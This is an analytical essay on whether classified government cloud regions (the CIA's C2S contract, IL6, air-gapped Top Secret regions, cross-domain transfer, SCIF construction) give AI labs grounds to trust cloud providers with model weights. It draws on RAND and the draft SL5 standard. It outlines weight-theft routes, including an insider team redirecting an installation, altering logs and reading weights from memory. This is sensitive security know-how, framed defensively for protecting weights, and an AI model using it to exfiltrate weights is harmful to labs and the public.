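# Classified government cloud regions as a model for trusting cloud providers with AI model weights

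## What a classified cloud region is, and the argument built on it

A classified cloud region is a group of data centers that a commercial cloud company builds and runs for government customers. It is cut off from the public internet, and agencies may keep Secret or Top Secret information there. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run cloud services of this kind for United States intelligence and defense agencies. The practice dates from 2013, when the Central Intelligence Agency gave Amazon a contract to build it a private cloud.

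AI had no part in that decision, but the arrangement now interests people in AI security. Foreign intelligence services have reason to steal the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most capable AI models. The companies that train these models, usually called frontier labs, often keep the weights on machines that belong to the same cloud companies. Anthropic, for example, serves its Claude models from data centers of all three. Some people argue that if the CIA can trust Amazon with its secrets, a lab can trust Amazon with its weights. Whether that follows depends on what the agencies demanded in exchange for their trust, and on how much of it a lab could demand too.

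### Classification levels

Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, American officials classify information by the harm they can reasonably expect its disclosure to do to national security. They mark it Confidential if they expect damage, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. To read any of it, a person needs a clearance, which the government grants after an investigation and which covers information up to a given level. The person also needs a job-related reason to see the particular item.

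Sensitive compartmented information, or SCI, is intelligence that could expose sources, methods or ways of analysis. The SCI label adds a restriction across the classification levels and is not a fourth level above Top Secret, as people often assume. Agencies divide SCI into compartments, and even someone with a Top Secret clearance can't see what is in a compartment until an official approves that person for it. Background investigations sometimes miss people who later betray secrets, and compartments limit how much any one of them can take.

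### From an ordinary region to a classified one

In an ordinary commercial region, the provider controls almost everything below the customer's own software. It owns or leases the buildings, employs or hires the guards and technicians, and owns the servers and the network between them. It also runs the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, so that a bank and a games studio can rent parts of the same server without seeing each other's data. People administer the cloud through the control plane, software that manages identities, encryption keys, updates and the creation of machines. When a customer asks for a new machine, the control plane picks a server, starts the machine there, attaches storage and sets who can reach it over the network.

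Customers can limit this power by encrypting stored files and network traffic with keys the provider does not hold. But a processor ordinarily has to decrypt data before computing on it, and whoever controls the machine at that moment can, in principle, read the data.

Government work needs a different sort of place. The Next Web (2026), reporting on the entry of the AI cloud company CoreWeave into classified work, described commercial AI clouds as huge shared regions that customers reach over the open internet, and gave this as the reason why a government cannot simply rent a slice of one. What replaces the slice is clearest at the Secret level, where the Defense Department publishes its conditions under the name Impact Level 6 (IL6). Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, a compliance page for customers, sets out the main ones:

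- The provider must dedicate the whole infrastructure to this use and house it in facilities that the government has approved for information of that classification.
- Processing, storage and management may connect only to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for Secret information. The control plane therefore moves inside the closed network along with the data.
- Tenants from outside the federal government must be on physically separate equipment. Federal tenants may share machines, with only software between them.
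- The provider's staff with access to the data must meet citizenship rules. Microsoft says that cleared US citizens operate its own Secret cloud.

A classified cloud region has much in common with a commercial one. Microsoft still runs the machines, and it says it developed its Secret cloud on the same principles and architecture as its commercial cloud. Software separates one agency from another in the same way that it separates commercial customers, such as a bank and a games studio. As in the commercial cloud, the regions are far apart so that one can take over if another fails. The Secret cloud has three, more than 500 miles apart.

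IL6 stops at Secret. Top Secret regions answer to the intelligence agencies' own rules, and the public detail on them is much thinner.

### What model weights are

A large AI model consists of a fairly small program and an enormous table of numbers, called weights. The program determines how the numbers combine, a design developers call the architecture. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. Lisa Thiergart, who directs an AI security project described below, says in the talk *Security* that weights tend to be stored in data centers full of specialized AI chips, though some are still on developers' own hardware.

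Nearly all the cost of making a model goes into producing its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief who has the weights therefore avoids the training cost, but still needs some computing power and the model's architecture, which RAND's researchers thought the thief might infer from the structure of the weights.

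A developer can lose control of a model if a single usable copy of its weights leaks. While the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor use, refuse requests and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines, and no one can get that copy back. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. A thief cannot use an encrypted file without its key, so the risk is concentrated where keys are stored and where chips compute on decrypted weights.

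The size of frontier model weights makes them easier to protect. They already ran to terabytes in 2024, and copying that much data takes time and creates noticeable network traffic. But selling access to a model makes its weights harder to protect, because the lab has to keep them on machines that customers can reach, at least indirectly, at all hours.

### Security Level 5

How much protection model weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to armed seizure of a building. It sorted attackers into five categories by their resources and set five security levels, each defined as the protection needed against one category. Security Level 5 (SL5) could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. Judgments about SL5 are the least certain, because the experts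 agreed much more about what weak attackers can do than about what strong ones can.

The SL5 Task Force has since tried to turn the top level into something a lab could build. The task force, a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, was founded in March 2025 and brings together staff of AI labs, data center operators, chip companies and government. It wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within about six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group's description of the project, acknowledges that current best practice at frontier labs falls short of SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead researcher of the RAND report, calls for a national effort to reach it.

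The Task Force's main product so far is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 as version 0.1 and labeled a preliminary draft. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and programs for vetting staff, and is written as a list of additions to the federal government's general catalog of security controls. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete version on top of IL6, so they treat the government's requirements for a Secret cloud as a minimum. By their reckoning, a lab that managed to obtain a Secret-grade region would still need further security measures.

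The draft calls for putting the lab's most sensitive systems on a network with no outside connections, and the systems that handle the weights directly on a still more isolated inner network, the Weight Enclave. The acknowledgments include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, with the caution that being listed does not mean endorsement. The draft has general rules for suppliers but none specifically for cloud providers.

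The stated threat is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly concerned with a lab close to fully automating its own AI research, whose internal models would be worth more to a rival state than anything it sells. Most commercial security plans are designed for far weaker adversaries. Agencies with Top Secret material, however, have always had to deal with adversaries of this kind, which is a large part of why the comparison with classified clouds appeals to people.

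### Where the provider stands

A secret's trust boundary includes every person and component that must behave properly for the secret to stay secret. For a letter in a home safe, that means the safe's owner, the safe itself and perhaps the locksmith. For model weights on rented machines, an important question is whether the boundary includes the cloud provider.

In an ordinary region, the provider is inside the security perimeter. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025) that a lab's weights are therefore at most as safe as its compute providers are. For example, if a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft ordered a team to copy Claude, the team could walk up to a server, or quietly redirect a new Claude installation to a machine of its choosing, and then alter the access logs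 and read the weights out of memory. Anthropic's safety policy at the time promised to protect its models against corporate espionage teams, and Habryka thought that the promise covered teams at its own providers.

Anthropic's staff disagreed in the comments. Jason Clinton, its deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied the same protections in cloud environments as everywhere else. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said that the scenario fell outside the policy, which excluded sophisticated insiders, and doubted that such teams exist. Habryka put the chance of an attempt by any of the three companies within a year at around 6 percent. Much of the exchange was about whether a provider's employees count as "insiders", but that hardly matters here, because a lab that leaves its provider's executives out of its threat model has decided to trust them.

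A lab could instead try to put the provider outside the boundary, so that the provider supplies power, space and machines but cannot read what runs on them. This is called confidential computing, and Thiergart and colleagues want a demanding form of it for AI accelerators, the chips that do a model's arithmetic. The manufacturer builds an identity key into each chip. When the chip starts, it measures its own firmware and signs the result with that key. The lab checks the signature remotely and only then sends the weights, still encrypted. Before decrypting anything, the chip blocks the host, the ordinary computer it is plugged into, from its memory. It also encrypts its results before the host can see them, so someone with full control of the host would find only ciphertext.

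Chips on sale in early 2026 did not go this far. According to the draft, the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended on a secure area in the host's processor, and vendors did not claim that commercial designs could withstand physical attacks, the kind Habryka described. A compromised host might also leak the weights by combining operations that are each permitted. The manufacturer must be trusted in any case, since a flaw planted during production would defeat all later protections.

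Classified regions mostly divide the provider instead, so that the government trusts a separate, vetted part of the company and keeps the rest out. At Microsoft, the trusted part consists of cleared US citizens who run dedicated machines on a closed network. Ordinary support engineers and commercial customers cannot log in. The agencies therefore trust a smaller part of the provider and know who is in it, but those people could still do great harm, as could a fault in the software Microsoft supplies.

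### The argument

The case for trusting a provider with weights on the strength of its government work has four premises.

1. Agencies keep their most damaging secrets on infrastructure that the providers built.
2. Those secrets have been kept.
3. Weights are enough like those secrets.
4. A lab can obtain the same conditions.

If all four hold, a frontier lab could reasonably trust the same companies with its weights, provided that it got those conditions.

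The first premise shows only that the agencies were willing to take a risk. The second is needed to show that the risk was a good one, and "kept" has to be read narrowly there. A theft by the cloud provider's staff, or through its software, would count directly against the premise, while an analyst walking out of an agency with documents is little evidence about the provider. The third is needed to apply the record to a different kind of secret. Weights would have to resemble intelligence reports only in the ways that determine how a secret gets out, such as who wants it, how many people and machines must handle it, and how far it can be isolated and still be useful.

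The fourth premise is easy to overlook. The agencies did not put their secrets in ordinary data centers, though people sometimes argue that a company able to guard Top Secret data brings some of that security to its ordinary data centers, and to a degree it may. Habryka's complaint was that Claude's weights seemed to be in ordinary data centers, without the precautions of the government clouds. To match those clouds, a lab would need isolation from outside networks, cleared staff, an official's formal decision to accept the remaining risk, and the laws and contracts that support all of these. A lab might arrange or buy some of these itself, but others may be available only in part, or only with a government's help.

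## How intelligence and defense agencies moved secrets onto commercial clouds

Agencies do keep their most damaging secrets on infrastructure that cloud providers built, as the argument's first premise claims. Since 2014, Amazon has run machines that hold Top Secret intelligence. But the premise covers arrangements ranging from rented space in the public cloud to an isolated building that Amazon only maintains, and a lab needs to know which of these the agencies accepted. Most of the answer is in the contracts and the legal disputes over them.

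### The CIA's copy of Amazon's cloud

In June 2012 the CIA invited bids for Commercial Cloud Services (C2S), a single cloud to serve every American intelligence agency, 17 of them at the time. The CIA rarely discusses its computers, so most of the public detail about the deal comes from two rulings issued after IBM lost the competition and protested. One came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress and reviews protests against federal contract awards. The other came from the US Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract suits against the government.

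According to GAO's *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), the winner of the CIA's contract would copy its existing public cloud, change the copy where necessary, and install and run it on government premises. Judge Wheeler, in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States* (2013), called the result a "custom clone". The CIA could spend up to $600 million during the base period, which allowed 270 days to get the cloud working and then four years of orders. It also had options for five more years.

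Bidders had to be established commercial providers already running a large public cloud. AT&T and Microsoft, which also bid, objected to parts of this rule, and the CIA dropped the wording they had challenged. The CIA evidently wanted a design that had already worked for large numbers of paying customers, and it planned to separate its copy of that design from those customers afterwards.

The service an agency ordered determined how much of the system it handed over to the provider. Under infrastructure as a service, the provider managed the network, storage, servers and virtualization, and the agency managed everything above them, starting with the operating system. Under platform as a service, the provider also managed the operating system and supporting software, and the agency supplied only its applications and data. In both cases, the provider's staff and software ran systems that held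 Top Secret material and could have done a lot of damage.

### Why the CIA paid more

The final choice was between Amazon and IBM. To compare prices, the CIA added the cost of setting up the cloud to the cost of filling six sets of sample orders over the base period. IBM bid $64.8 million, which the CIA raised to $93.9 million because it thought IBM had not followed the pricing instructions. Amazon's total was higher, at $148.1 million, but the CIA signed with Amazon on February 14, 2013.

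The official who chose Amazon over IBM wrote that IBM's price advantage of $54 million over five years did not outweigh Amazon's technical strengths. She expected a better system to be easier for agencies to start using, and more of them to adopt it. She also thought the price gap was smaller than it looked. IBM wanted a guaranteed minimum payment of $39 million, compared with Amazon's $25 million, and its terms would have let it renegotiate after the second year if sales were low. IBM had also failed to show that its public cloud could automatically add or remove computing power for customers' own applications, not just for IBM's.

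The evaluators graded security only as pass or fail, and both companies passed, whereas they graded the technical proposals on a scale that included "marginal", "very good" and "exceptional". The extra $54 million therefore doesn't show that the CIA thought Amazon safer than IBM. It also doesn't show that the CIA was careless about security, because the contract required an official assessment of the finished cloud under ICD 503, the intelligence agencies' directive on authorizing computer systems.

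### IBM's protest and the two rulings

IBM protested to GAO within two weeks of the award, and in June 2013 GAO upheld the protest on two grounds.

The first concerned how the CIA compared prices. One set of sample orders involved processing 100 terabytes of data on machines that were always busy. IBM's first bid, like the other bids, covered a year of continuous processing, but its final bid covered only one run per order and was much cheaper. The CIA therefore scaled IBM's price up to a full year, or 243 runs. GAO accepted the CIA's reading of the instructions. But Amazon's bid did not state how long a run would take, so the CIA could not know how many runs Amazon's price covered. GAO concluded that the two prices had no common basis for comparison.

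The second ground concerned security, and it bears more directly on trust. The CIA's terms required the contractor to certify that it would undertake to ensure that any software it provided was free of viruses, including any that could reveal data to unauthorized people. After choosing Amazon but before signing the contract, the CIA agreed, at Amazon's request, to limit the certification to software that Amazon itself had developed and provided. This excluded third-party and open-source software. Amazon's proposal included a good deal of both, such as the MySQL database, Red Hat Linux and security tools from other companies.

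The CIA seems not to have noticed what it was giving up. Its contracting officer testified that he would have objected if the agency had looked at the change more closely, and the CIA admitted it had thought Amazon was still certifying everything. The CIA then argued that the change hardly mattered, because other parts of the contract already required protection against malicious code. By its own account, the new wording removed both the certification, which the CIA thought Amazon met by signing the contract, and a duty to tell the contracting officer immediately about any malicious code. GAO did not see why losing that duty was unimportant. It also held that the CIA could not relax a rule for one bidder alone, and recommended reopening the competition.

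When the CIA agreed to reopen the competition, Amazon sued. Judge Wheeler ruled for Amazon from the bench on October 7, 2013, and issued his written opinion at the end of the month. His main reason was that IBM had no real chance of winning, a point GAO had hardly considered. A company can challenge an award only if it would have had a substantial chance of getting the contract without the error, and IBM's proposal was weaker than Amazon's on almost everything except price.

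Wheeler also found that IBM had raised both objections too late. IBM had noticed the ambiguity in the sample order before it first bid, and had asked the CIA about it, so it should have protested then. He accused IBM of changing its price to have grounds for a protest if it lost, which IBM strongly denied. On the virus clause, the bidding terms had allowed companies to propose their own commercial conditions, and IBM had tried to limit its responsibility for other companies' software. Wheeler agreed with the CIA that the clause was redundant. The agency had by then removed it from the bidding terms.

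GAO asked whether the CIA had treated the bidders equally, and Wheeler asked whether any mistake had harmed IBM, under a standard that gives agencies a lot of latitude. Neither ruled on whether the cloud was safe, and Wheeler's opinion does not address GAO's point about the duty to report malicious code. The court's decision in Amazon's favor therefore adds little to the case for trusting Amazon.

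The episode is more useful for showing where a provider's promises stopped. Amazon was willing to certify its own code, and for everything else in the cloud the CIA relied on the general security standards in the contract and its own assessment. I think advocates of the analogy should take this part of the C2S story most seriously, because other companies' code is also inside the trust boundary, and the amount of it has grown. Nextgov's *A decade-old risk led to ‘phenomenal partnership’* reports that the business software company Salesforce now runs an accredited version of its product in Amazon's Top Secret region, and names Palantir, which makes data analysis software, among the firms that use Amazon to reach air-gapped customers.

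### Later regions and their authorizations

C2S started going live in August 2014, according to *Intelligence community loves its new Amazon cloud* (Darrow, 2015), published in Fortune. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes maps and satellite images, was the first agency to put an application on it. Jason Hess, the agency's cloud security manager, argued that a single shared installation is easier to protect because it is less complex than many older data centers. He was speaking at a conference that Amazon sponsored, but the reasoning is plausible. However, consolidation also means that one provider's mistake can now affect all the agencies at once. An engineer at the defense contractor Raytheon reported problems with automatic scaling, the feature on which IBM had lost marks, and expected fixes within six months.

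The C2S installation became Amazon's first Top Secret region, and others followed over the next twelve years.

| Date | Provider | Step |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Amazon | First Top Secret region begins operating |
| November 2017 | Amazon | First Secret region opens, with IL6 authorization the same month |
| Before August 2021 | Microsoft | Secret regions receive IL6 and intelligence authorization |
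| August 2021 | Microsoft | Top Secret regions become generally available |
| 2021 | Amazon | Second Top Secret region opens |
| 2024 | Google | Air-gapped cloud receives authorization for Secret and Top Secret intelligence work |
| 2025 | Google | Air-gapped cloud receives IL6 authorization |
| October 2025 | Amazon | Second Secret region opens |
| June 2026 | Amazon | First Secret region opens to defense contractors |

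Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, describes its 2014 region as the first air-gapped commercial cloud that the government accredited for classified work (*Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025*).

An approval from one part of the government does not automatically count for another. When the Secret region opened in 2017, AWS had a provisional IL6 authorization from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Defense Department's networks. But according to AWS, the region had not yet been assessed under the intelligence agencies' directive. Intelligence agencies could use the region through C2S, while other customers needed their own contract and access to a Secret-level network.

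The second regions were for resilience. Amazon's two Top Secret regions are more than 1,000 miles apart, and AWS divides each into groups of data centers with separate buildings and backup power. The Army's chief information officer welcomed the second Secret region as a backup site, though a backup also adds a place from which secrets could be stolen.

Microsoft took the same route some years after Amazon. Its Secret cloud obtained both the IL6 authorization and one under ICD 503, and Microsoft opened it to intelligence, defense and civilian agencies. Microsoft launched the Top Secret version with more than 60 services in several air-gapped regions, after the government had authorized the infrastructure and accredited the buildings. The launch announcements are marketing, and their claims about unmatched innovation deserve little weight. The authorizations deserve more, since an official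 had to sign each one.

Google came last. The government authorized an air-gapped version of Google's cloud that can run in a customer's own building, so it need not be a region like Amazon's and Microsoft's. It is closer to the original C2S idea of a copy on the customer's premises.

### From one provider to several

For most of the decade after 2013, Amazon was the only commercial provider that met the intelligence agencies' requirements for Top Secret data. In 2020 the CIA moved to a broader contract, Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), under which Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM compete for individual orders. A company on the contract still had to build a cloud that the agencies would authorize.

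The Defense Department tried and failed to do what the CIA had done in 2013. Its contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), would have paid a single provider up to $10 billion over ten years. Microsoft won it in October 2019. Amazon sued, alleging that President Trump's hostility to the company had influenced the decision, and a judge stopped most of the work in early 2020. The department cancelled the contract in July 2021, saying that its needs had changed. In December 2022 it replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), which has a ceiling of $9 billion. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for work under JWCC at every classification level.

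The JEDI dispute was about which company should get the contract, not whether a commercial provider could be trusted with secrets. By then, the Defense Department had authorized at least one of the two contenders to do the work.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, stayed with Amazon alone for a large part of its data, under a $10 billion contract with the internal name WildandStormy. Scott Fear, the NSA's chief information officer, said at an Amazon conference that the agency was three or four years into moving its capabilities to Amazon's cloud and was bringing new data centers online for the purpose. He said the NSA wanted access to billions of dollars of commercial investment in technology that had been hard to bring into its air-gapped systems, a reason that had little to do with security. La'Naia Jones, his counterpart at the CIA, called the relationship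 with Amazon phenomenal.

These officials spoke at the supplier's own event, so their praise is weak evidence. The contracts are better evidence, since two agencies with long experience of C2S chose to put more on Amazon's cloud. Even so, an agency that has spent years moving its systems to one provider would find it expensive to leave, and might renew without being entirely happy. Agencies also could not have taken undetected thefts into account when they renewed.

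### Contractors and nuclear weapons data

Until 2026, a defense contractor with classified work generally had to build and maintain its own computers for it. On June 30, Amazon announced AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, a service that lets contractors put that work in the older of its two Secret regions. MeriTalk's *AWS Unveils Classified Cloud for Defense Contractors, New Funding Initiatives* reports that the service followed several years of work with two Defense Department agencies, one responsible for networks and the other for overseeing contractors that hold classified information. Each contractor gets its own tenancy in the region and connects to it by private line from a secure facility it already has. Northrop Grumman, which builds military aircraft, was the first to use the service. Amazon says a contractor can set up a new classified environment in days, instead of the months it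 used to take to buy hardware and fit out a building.

This is the closest any provider has come to offering what a lab might want, a way for a private company to rent space in an existing classified region. But the service is for members of the National Industrial Security Program, the government's scheme for companies and research institutions that handle classified information, and the work they bring must be classified. Commercial model weights ordinarily are not classified, so a lab could not use the service for them unless the government first brought them into the classified system.

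On the same day, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, announced a cloud built with Amazon for Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is a separate legal category covering the design and production of nuclear weapons. NNSA (2026) called the cloud a significant milestone in modernizing its systems. The cloud will connect distant laboratories, plants and production sites, and engineers will use it for design, simulation and data analysis, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data*.

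This may be the most striking case for the first premise. Like model weights, weapon designs are technical, valuable to rival states and impossible to take back once leaked. However, the agency has authorized the cloud only up to Secret, and the cloud has been running for only a few months, so it is too early to tell whether such secrets will stay safe there. Amazon says it plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing capacity for government, across its Secret and Top Secret regions and its unclassified government cloud.

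### Allied governments

Other governments have followed, mostly with the same kind of separation. In 2024 Australia agreed to have Amazon build it a Top Secret cloud. In November 2025 NATO's communications and information agency signed a contract for Google's air-gapped cloud, which Google Cloud (2025) says keeps the data on NATO territory and under the agency's direct control.

*NATO's thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amazon became the first provider approved to handle sensitive data for all NATO members. The approval covers ordinary commercial regions, but only for information marked NATO Restricted, the lowest of the alliance's four levels. ITPro's *AWS becomes first hyperscaler to secure 'NATO Restricted' approval* says members may use any of Amazon's 15 regions in NATO countries, after Spain's national cryptographic center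 assessed the services against a NATO directive for the public cloud. Each country's institutions must still go through national accreditation, according to Wprost's *NATO zatwierdziło chmurę Amazona. AWS dopuszczony do danych „RESTRICTED”*.

A June 2026 tender shows more clearly what NATO wants for more demanding work. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026), the command responsible for modernizing the alliance's forces, asked for bids on two kinds of cloud. One is physically air-gapped, and the command describes it as fully isolated and uses the phrase "maximum assurance" only for this kind. The other is a commercial cloud that relies on encryption and confidential computing to keep the provider out. So NATO is at least willing to buy the second design, which would suit a lab best.

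### What the agencies trusted

The agencies trusted the providers' engineering. The CIA insisted on a company whose public cloud already worked at scale, paid a large premium for the better technical design, and asked for a copy of that cloud, which would include any undiscovered flaws in the original. The agencies also trusted the providers' cleared staff, since the CIA had the provider keep operating C2S after building it.

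Intelligence and defense agencies put their secrets in classified systems separate from the public cloud, which they did not trust with this material. The government assessed each system before letting secrets in. When a provider would not vouch for part of the software, as with code that Amazon had not written, the CIA relied on its own checks.

Commercial customers have tended to overlook the difference between the CIA's cloud and their own. Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business at the time, told Darrow that companies nervous about security were reassured by the C2S award, reasoning that what was good enough for the CIA was probably good enough for them. They were right about the design, which was the same for both clouds, but the CIA's data was in a separate building that Amazon's ordinary staff could not enter.

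## Isolation: what an air gap separates and what still crosses it

The CIA's copy of Amazon's cloud had no connection to the public internet, and neither do the classified regions that followed it. Despite this separation, called an air gap, agencies still put data into these clouds, analysts work in them from other cities, and the providers update the software. A lab that wants the same protection for its weights needs to know what an air gap stops and what gets past it.

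### What counts as an air gap

The government's official definition of an air gap, which USC's *Glossary Cybersecurity Terms from CISA* (2020) reproduces, requires that two systems have no physical connection and that people move any data between them by hand. Carrying a disk from one machine to the other therefore leaves the air gap intact, but connecting them with a cable removes it, however strictly a firewall filters the traffic.

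Companies often use "air gap" more loosely. TechTarget's *air gapping* includes "logical" air gaps, where two systems share a network and only encryption or access rules separate them. These don't meet the official definition, and an attacker can cross them remotely by stealing a password or exploiting a software flaw.

A private network in an ordinary cloud is less isolated than an air-gapped one. Amazon's version gives each customer a "logically isolated section" of its cloud (AWS, *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure*, 2020), with its own addresses and rules about what may connect. Other customers' programs can still run on the same servers, and the customer manages the network over the internet through a control plane shared with other customers. Anyone who takes over an administrator's account can open the network to outside connections.

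A flaw in the hypervisor matters less in a data center that serves a single customer, because no other customers share the machines. Dedicating the data center to one customer doesn't reduce the risk from its outside network connections or from provider engineers who administer the machines remotely.

AWS GovCloud, which Amazon opened in 2011 for sensitive but unclassified government work, is more isolated than Amazon's ordinary cloud but is not air-gapped. AWS keeps these regions physically separate from its others, lets only vetted US citizens administer them, and issues credentials that work nowhere else. But customers reach GovCloud at addresses on the public internet, so an attacker anywhere can at least try to log in. Each GovCloud account also has a partner account in Amazon's ordinary cloud, which receives the bills and is the only place to see usage reports. Agencies, contractors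 and universities can sign up, and a frontier lab might qualify.

| Arrangement | Connection to the public internet | Who runs the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Private network in an ordinary region | Yes, at least for administration | The provider's ordinary staff |
| Single-customer data center | Usually | Usually the provider's ordinary staff |
| AWS GovCloud | Yes, but only approved customers can log in | Vetted US citizens at Amazon |
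| Classified region | None | Cleared US citizens at the provider |
| Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped | None | Google or a partner company, in the customer's building |

### What a classified region has of its own

Disconnecting an ordinary region from the internet would break it, because much of the software it depends on runs elsewhere. A provider building a classified region therefore has to put a second copy of that software inside it.

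The most important system to duplicate is the identity system, which checks who is making a request and what they may do. Someone who controls it can grant themselves access to everything else. Amazon groups its cloud regions into partitions, and AWS's *Partitions* describes a "hard boundary" between them. Each partition has its own identity system, and credentials from one do not work in another. Services that copy data or join networks between regions do not work across partitions either. Ordinary regions, Chinese regions and GovCloud each have their own partition, and AWS has further partitions for Secret and Top Secret work. An intruder who took over the identity system of Amazon's commercial cloud would have no login for the classified regions.

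Microsoft's Secret cloud duplicates a similar set of services. *Introduction to Microsoft Azure Government Secret* (mark_serafine, 2021), a post on a company blog, lists a user directory, a vault for encryption keys, the web portal for administrators, the program that creates machines, and monitoring and backup tools. All of these run on the closed side, as IL6 requires. The keys stay there too, so someone who breaks into Microsoft's commercial key service can't reach them.

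Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021) reports that Microsoft's classified clouds are physically separate, down to their own optical fiber. On a sales page, AWS claims "complete physical and network isolation" for its Top Secret cloud. Outsiders can't check that claim, though government assessors have examined the system.

"Complete" needs qualifying, because the same page advertises high-bandwidth lines from agencies' own networks straight into the cloud. Microsoft's customers connect over classified networks or private lines from across the continental United States, and Amazon encourages customers to run their systems across both of its Top Secret regions. Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data* accurately describes the second of these as shut off from the rest of the internet. But the gap surrounds the whole closed network and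 everyone on it, so a disloyal analyst with an account, or a hacker already on SIPRNet, is on the same side of it as the data. Only logins, permissions and encryption keep them from opening a particular file.

### How data and software get in

A classified region needs regular deliveries of software fixes and data from outside. Engineers keep finding flaws in cloud software, and without the fixes the classified copy would become easier to attack every month. Agencies also want to combine secret material with public data.

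For a long time, staff moved data between unclassified and Secret workspaces by burning files onto CDs and walking them over, a practice known as sneaker-net. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) reports that the Defense Information Systems Agency received approval to transfer data electronically. Its software developers can now do so through an Amazon product called a cross-domain solution.

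A cross-domain solution is a controlled connection between networks with different levels of secrecy. AWS's *What is a Cross-Domain Solution?* describes two kinds. One is a one-way device, which commonly uses a single strand of optical fiber with a transmitter at the less secret end and a receiver at the other. Because the secret end has no transmitter, a hacker cannot send data back along that fiber, even with control of the software. The other kind, a guard, checks each item against a set of rules before letting it through. A guard can work in both directions, but its protection depends on the quality of the rules and the software that applies them.

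Amazon's Diode service moves files one way into its classified regions. A customer puts a file in Amazon's ordinary storage, and Diode delivers it to the classified region. At the end of 2020, Amazon offered Diode only for supplying the US government, and a company could not use it to send files to its own isolated network.

An automated transfer like this means the region no longer has an air gap under the official definition, which requires people to move the data. The agencies seem to have thought the trade worthwhile, and they may well be right. A fiber that carries light one way is more predictable than a person carrying discs, who can lose one or take one home. But the connection also makes it easier to bring in software. AWS announced that intelligence agencies could get 170 products from 30 outside vendors inside the Secret region, and each product will need updates that could carry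 a flaw.

One-way devices work fairly well for protecting model weights, because a lab could send terabytes of training data in through one without opening a route out for the weights. Getting useful results out is harder.

### A Google cloud in the customer's building

Amazon and Microsoft run their classified regions in buildings they manage. Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped is a set of racks that sits in the customer's data center and, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, needs no connection to Google. Google surveys the site for space, power and cooling, draws up a design, and has a hardware manufacturer ship the racks. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped frequently asked questions* says the equipment is industry standard, but customers can't supply their own because Google sells the hardware and software only together. A production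 system starts at four racks. An evaluation setup costs at least $300,000 a month.

To bring in software, someone downloads it on a machine with internet access, copies it to a portable drive, carries the drive inside and computes a checksum, a short code derived from the file's contents. If it differs from the original file's checksum, the file changed on the way. If the two match, the customer has the file Google released, though that file could still contain a flaw that someone planted at Google before the release. Google allows SHA-256 and MD5 checksums. A careful customer would use SHA-256, because researchers showed about twenty years ago how to make two different files with the same MD5 checksum.

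Either Google or a partner company runs the system. The first partner Google signed was Proximus, a Belgian telecommunications company, for Belgium and Luxembourg. Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* sets out a typical division of work:

- The infrastructure operator tests and installs the hardware, sets up the network and storage, applies updates, watches the security logs and responds to incidents.
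- The customer's administrators manage user accounts, decide who may use what, and configure their own networks.

The operator installs the machines and updates the software, and in most designs someone who does that can find a way to the data. So what Google can still do depends mainly on whether it is the operator. If it is, its employees have roughly the access that Amazon's cleared staff have in a classified region, but they work in a building where the customer controls entry. If a partner is the operator, Google can act only through the software it writes and the advice it gives. Either way, no one at Google's offices can log in, because no network connects them to the system.

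The location of the hardware matters in Habryka's scenario, where a cloud executive orders a team to copy the weights. The team would have to get past the lab's guards if the hardware were in the lab's own building, but in a provider's data center only the provider's own rules and staff would stop them. The lab would still depend on Google's code, and it would have to supply a secure building and guards. It would also need far more than four racks, and whether the product could grow that much depends partly on cost and capacity.

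### Walls, doors and stray signals

Cutting the network connections does little good if a thief can walk into the building or pick up its signals from outside. Intelligence Community Directive 705, which took effect in 2010, sets the intelligence agencies' rules for constructing SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities). Microsoft's Secret cloud is in buildings that meet these standards, and so is its Top Secret cloud, according to Microsoft's *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions*.

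Thiergart and colleagues took the directive as the basis for the buildings in their draft SL5 Standard. They want:

- a continuous shell of walls, floor and ceiling, with seals wherever pipes, ducts or cables pass through
- enough soundproofing that nobody outside can overhear a conversation
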